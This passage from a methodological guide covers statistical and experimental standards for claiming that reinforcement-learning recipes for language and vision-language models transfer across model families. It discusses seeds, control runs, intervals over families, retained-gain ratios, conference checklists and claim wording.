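Training without the picture and training on random rewards have produced large gains on some models, so each family needs its own control runs. Earlier experiments used answer checks instead of a learned reward, but the lab can adapt both controls to a reward model. It can run the first control by giving the policy a gray canvas while the reward model still receives the picture. It can randomize rewards by shuffling the reward model's scores among the answers to each question. Shuffling removes the information about which answer is better but keeps the spread of the scores, which affects how fast a policy learns.

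The scoring program can also create differences between model families. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained text models from three families using GRPO with checkable answers. They scored the same responses to 1,319 school mathematics problems in several ways. A strict program accepted an answer only if it followed four hash marks, while a tolerant one searched the whole response for the answer.

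| Model | Strict score, before and after | Gain, strict | Gain, tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1 → 75.4 | 64.3 | 3.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2 → 41.5 | 31.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7 → 91.6 | 13.9 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6 → 85.4 | 19.8 | 3.8 |

The small Qwen model gained twice as much as SmolLM2 on the strict score, but about the same on the tolerant one. Most of the strict gain came from learning where to put the answer, and the small Qwen model had more to learn about this. Before training, rephrasing the prompt alone raised its strict score from 11.1 to 54.4. A lab should therefore score every backbone in at least two ways and have people check a sample.

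### Count training runs, not questions

Two runs of the same recipe on the same backbone can end at different scores, because the order of the questions and the sampled answers differ. The usual formula for the number of seeds (independent runs) in each arm is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference between the arms and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across seeds. The constant 15.7 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning after pretraining, arrives at 16 seeds per arm for a 5-point gain and about 100 for a 2-point gain. Those figures imply a $\sigma$ of about 5 points. If a lab's own runs vary by only 1 point, four seeds are enough for a 2-point gain, so it pays to measure the spread early.

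Only variation between independent training runs belongs in $\sigma$. Chen and colleagues report 95% intervals for their benchmark scores, such as 74.04 ± 0.39 for a 7B model, but these come from ten rounds of sampled answers. They measure how repeatable the test is, and a second training run could score well outside them. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) and Mao and colleagues both use the training run as the unit of analysis, and Mao and colleagues point out that 200 questions do not count as 200 seeds.

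In *Why2Speak* (2026), three runs with the same reward produced values of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on one measure of a model's behavior. Each result was statistically significant within its own run, but the sign changed between runs. The spread across runs was also larger than the difference between the two rewards under study.

Chang and colleagues handled variation between seeds well in another experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to put its answers in a box, then asked it to put them after hash marks, which it had done 95% of the time before this training. They used five seeds, and within each seed the two training arms shared the same data and order. The changes were −35, −70, +3, −36 and −74 percentage points. They had fixed the last two seeds in advance and reported all five. A lab that ran only the third seed would have concluded that there was no problem, even though its margin of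 error from the 1,319 questions would have been at most 2.7 points.

Pairing seeds in this way removes some of the random variation that both arms share. The benefit is limited because the models in the two arms soon generate different answers and diverge. Five pairs are also slightly too few to reach significance at the 0.05 level in the exact test that Mao and colleagues use, which compares the observed total with the totals from every way of flipping the signs of the differences. Even if all five differences have the same sign, the p-value is $2/2^5$, or 0.0625. With six pairs, it can be as low as 0.031.

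### The interval over families

Suppose the recipe gains 1 point on Qwen, 3 on Llama and 5 on Gemma. The mean is 3, and it is tempting to write "improves VLMs by 3 points on average." The standard deviation of the three gains is 2, so the standard error of their mean is $2/\sqrt{3}$, or 1.15. With only three values, the 95% t-interval extends 4.30 standard errors each way:

$$3 \pm 4.30 \times 1.15 \approx 3 \pm 5.0$$

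It runs from about −2 to 8. Three gains out of three are compatible with an average gain of zero across families.

Using thousands of test questions doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the lab measured each gain on 10,000 questions, and training changed the outcome on a fifth of them. The standard error due to the questions would be about 0.45 points for each gain. If the lab pooled all 30,000 results as though they were independent, it would get an interval from 2.5 to 3.5. That interval is fair for these three trained models on questions of this kind, but it doesn't account for the possibility that another family might have gained 0 or 7.

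The variance of the mean shows where the uncertainty comes from:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar g) = \frac{1}{F}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{S} + \frac{\nu^2}{n}\right)$$

Here $F$ is the number of families, $S$ the seeds per family and $n$ the questions. The standard deviations are $\tau$ for the true gains of different families, $\sigma$ for the gains from different seeds and $\nu$ for the changes on single questions. Adding questions shrinks only the last term, so even unlimited questions would reduce the half-width in the example only from 5.0 to about 4.8. Every term shrinks as families are added. If the mean stayed at 3 and the standard deviation at 2, the interval would change with the number of families as follows.

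| Families | 95% interval for the mean gain | 95% range for the gain on one new family |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.0 to 8.0 | −6.9 to 12.9 |
| 4 | −0.2 to 6.2 | −4.1 to 10.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 to 5.5 | −3.1 to 9.1 |
| 6 | 0.9 to 5.1 | −2.6 to 8.6 |
| 10 | 1.6 to 4.4 | −1.7 to 7.7 |

The last column matters to someone who wants to use the recipe on an untested backbone. Even if the average gain across ten families is clearly positive, the recipe could plausibly make an eleventh worse.

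A lab can also use the formula to decide how to divide a fixed number of runs between families and seeds. Suppose 2.25 of the example's variance of 4 comes from seeds and the rest from real differences between families. Twelve runs give a half-width of about 3.8 points when spread over three families with four seeds each, and about 1.8 points with six families and two seeds each. Adding families therefore helps more than adding seeds when the claim is about families in general, but a lab making a claim about one named backbone should use all twelve runs on that backbone.

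All these intervals are rough. The t-interval assumes that the families are a random sample from some population and that their gains are normally distributed. In practice, labs pick popular models that run on their hardware, many of these models share ancestors, and three values are too few to check whether the gains are normally distributed. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) is stricter. It treats its models as "fixed cases, not independent population draws", and its intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. That is sound for a paper that makes no claim about other models, but it doesn't solve the problem for a paper that does. The interval over families, though rough, at least shows how little three results establish.

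Multilingual research has the same difficulty with languages. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) resamples the languages as well as the results within each one, and warns that leaving out sources of variation can make differences between models look more significant than they are. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) fits a statistical model with separate random terms for family, model, language and question template. A transfer study could use a similar statistical model if it let the gain vary by family. A random term for each family's overall score would account only for some families being stronger, so the interval for the gain would still be too narrow. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats questions as random and models as fixed, which is suitable for finding the best of six particular models.

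Small test sets are a separate problem. The *MM-RLHF* test of reward models has 170 pairs, so a score of 84% carries a margin of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.84\times 0.16}{170}} \approx 0.055$$

or 5.5 points each way. The real margin is larger if some pairs share a question, and larger again if the claim is about the training method, since another seed would give a different reward model. A lab would need about 1,300 pairs to bring the margin down to 2 points. Two reward models that disagree on a fifth of the 170 pairs would have to differ by almost 7 points before the gap stood out from chance.

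### The share of the gain retained

A natural way to sum up transfer is to divide the new gain by the original one:

$$R = \frac{g_{\text{new}}}{g_{\text{original}}}$$

If a recipe raises Qwen's score by 10 points and Llama's by 7, it retained 70% of its gain. This ratio, $R$, is easy to read but misleading when a model already scores close to the maximum. Suppose Qwen goes from 60 to 72 out of 100 and Gemma from 92 to 96. $R$ is only 33%, although training removed 30% of Qwen's errors and 50% of Gemma's.

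The Korean company Naver built KMed-31B, a medical text model, by training Gemma-4-31B with a mixture of answer checks and AI judges that apply rubrics, then repeated the recipe on Qwen3.8-27B. With long reasoning switched on, Gemma rose from 23.8 to 51.5 on HealthBench Hard, a test of health conversations, and Qwen rose from 35.6 to 50.1. $R$ is only 52%, but Qwen started higher and so had less to gain, and the two models finished within 1.4 points of each other.

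A small original gain makes $R$ unstable. If the original gain is 1 point, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 1.98, and the new gain is exactly 1 point, then $R$ is 100%, but the data are compatible with anything from about 50% to 5,000%. If the interval for the original gain includes zero, $R$ has no upper limit.

The KMed developers used a related ratio to measure how much of their specialist models' improvement a single combined model recovered. The combined Gemma model recovered 153% on one set of medical exam questions, amounting to 2.5 points, and 82% on HealthBench Hard, amounting to 18.9 points.

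$R$ also tends to be too low when the lab chose its settings on the original backbone. If the true gain is 4 points on both families but chance made the chosen settings appear to gain 5 on the first, $R$ is 80% even though the full gain transferred. The choice of scoring program can also change $R$. SmolLM2 retains 49% of the small Qwen model's gain under Chang and colleagues' strict program and 105% under their tolerant one.

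A paper should therefore report the starting and final scores for every backbone, and add $R$ only if the original gain is several standard errors above zero. Chen and colleagues recommend separate scores for each level of difficulty. These would also show whether a low $R$ comes from easy questions that the new backbone could already answer.

The KMed work is also a good example of how to word a claim of transfer. Its abstract reports only that the recipe raised both HealthBench scores on another base model. The text notes that this run doesn't isolate the effect of model family, because the main Gemma run had long reasoning switched off. It also notes that most configurations were trained only once.

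### Checklists and conference rules

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, propose a short checklist for papers that make general claims about language models. It has three questions:

1. Does any main result state, imply or depend on a claim that a pretrained model's behavior generalizes?
2. If so, have the researchers identified the system clearly, and is it stable and available for others to check?
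3. Is there enough information about the model to support that kind of claim?

The answer to the first question can be "no" if a paper claims only that at least one model behaved in a certain way at one time (an existence proof). "Our recipe reduced hallucinations in this checkpoint of Qwen2.5-VL-7B" is close to such a claim, but "Our recipe reduces hallucinations in VLMs" is broader, whether the paper states it or only implies it.

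For the second question, a link and a download date are enough for open weights. An AI judge accessed over the internet is harder to specify because it can change. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test on prime numbers where the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between versions released three months apart. If a lab used such a judge to score Qwen in March and Gemma in June, a change in the judge could look like a difference between families. The lab should score all the arms at the same time and keep the models' answers so that others can rescore them.

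The information needed for the third question depends on the claim. Scoring a model on a benchmark may require only its text output. To say that a design feature caused a difference, researchers need to know enough about the design and training data to rule out other causes. Qwen, Llama and Gemma are released without their full pretraining data, so a lab can report that they responded differently but can't easily explain the difference. A VLM built on OLMo would help because OLMo's developers publish its pretraining data.

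The checklist doesn't ask how many families or seeds a study used, because it deals mainly with closed models. Conference rules come closer to covering this. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires a completed checklist with every 2026 submission. Its guidelines say that claims should reflect how far the results can be expected to generalize, and that authors should state which source of variation their error bars capture. Authors should also disclose whether the project used more compute than the reported experiments, including on failed ones, which gives readers a hint of unreported re-runs. But an author may answer "no" to the question about error bars and explain that they would take too much compute.

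ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, for conferences on language processing, covers tuning more closely. Authors should describe their search for settings even if it didn't produce the best result, name the data they used to choose them, and say whether a number is from a single run, an average or a maximum. These conferences now publish the completed checklist with each accepted paper, and misleading answers can lead to rejection without review, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). ICML, another machine learning conference, has its 2026 reviewers rate whether the evidence adequately supports a paper's central claims.

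These rules don't set a minimum number of families or seeds. A paper with one seed on two related backbones can meet all of them if it reports those limits and keeps its claims narrow. Reviewers can use the rules to object to a claim like "general and robust", but they still have to notice that the backbones share a language model.

### What the tests cost

The full design is expensive. Crossing three policies with three reward models, with three seeds each, takes 27 runs. Two controls on each family add 18, and two more sizes of Gemma add 6, for a total of 51 before any tuning. The online stage for InternVL3.5-8B took about 5,500 GPU hours, so 51 runs of that size would take about 280,000. Few university groups could pay for that, and a company might reasonably prefer to use the compute on new methods.

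A group with little compute can run a useful test with 12 training runs. It can take two small backbones with unrelated language models, such as Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and train each with the real reward and with shuffled scores, using three paired seeds per backbone. If the real reward does better in all six pairs, the sign-flipping test gives a p-value of 0.031. A single reversal would raise it to at least 0.06. With all six pairs in agreement, the group could report that the recipe beat shuffled rewards on these two models. The results wouldn't support claims about larger models or about families in general, and without blind runs they wouldn't show that the models made better use of the image. If the group cares more about reusing reward models, it can instead use the 12 runs for the four-cell table, with three seeds per cell.

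Three seeds are a sensible minimum. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning outside language models, measured how the 95% interval around an average score narrowed with more seeds. The half-width was about 90% of the average with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, so the third seed narrowed the interval far more than the fourth and fifth combined.

One run on an unrelated backbone should come before the third seed on Qwen, because it can reveal that a recipe seriously harms that backbone. A best-of-N test should also come early, to catch a reward model that ranks another family's answers badly.

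Some researchers object to the statistics themselves. In *standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) complains of "statistics creep" in the NeurIPS checklist, which had a single line about error bars in 2021 and has grown since. Recht still thinks it is worth checking whether a result is stable or wildly variable. A transfer study mostly needs that check, and readers would learn more from a plain list of every run on every backbone than from an elaborate test on one backbone.

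Cost is a good reason not to demand 51 runs from every paper, let alone 100 seeds of a 72B model. It doesn't justify a broad claim, because a lab can narrow its claim without running more experiments. NeurIPS has a category for ideas whose scope is too large to validate in one paper, and it still expects strong support for the claims in those papers. A lab that can afford to test only one backbone should name it in the abstract and release its code and reward model, so that other groups can run the recipe on their own backbones.

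### Wording and the least evidence for it

The numbers of seeds and families below are judgments based on the calculations above, and noisy training may need more.

| Wording | Least evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Worked on Qwen2.5-VL-7B in our run" | One run, with scores before and after |
| "Works on Qwen2.5-VL-7B" | At least three seeds, all reported, and a gain that is large compared with their spread |
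| "Transfers to Llama-3.2-Vision" | The same on that backbone, with the tuning stated and a random-reward control |
| "Transfers without retuning" | The same, with every setting fixed before the first run on the new backbone |
| "The reward model transfers to Llama policies" | A Llama policy trained against it, another trained against a Llama-based reward model, and an outside grader |
| "Works from 4B to 27B" | Both ends and at least one size between them, in one family, with starting scores |
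| "Improves use of the image" | A clear lead over blind training on questions that need the image |
| "Robust across model families" | At least five or six families with unrelated language models, an interval over families that stays above zero, and every failure reported |
| "Robust to misleading captions" | Scores with and without the captions, before and after training, on each backbone named |
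| "Works on any VLM" | No set of tests is enough, so name the models tested |
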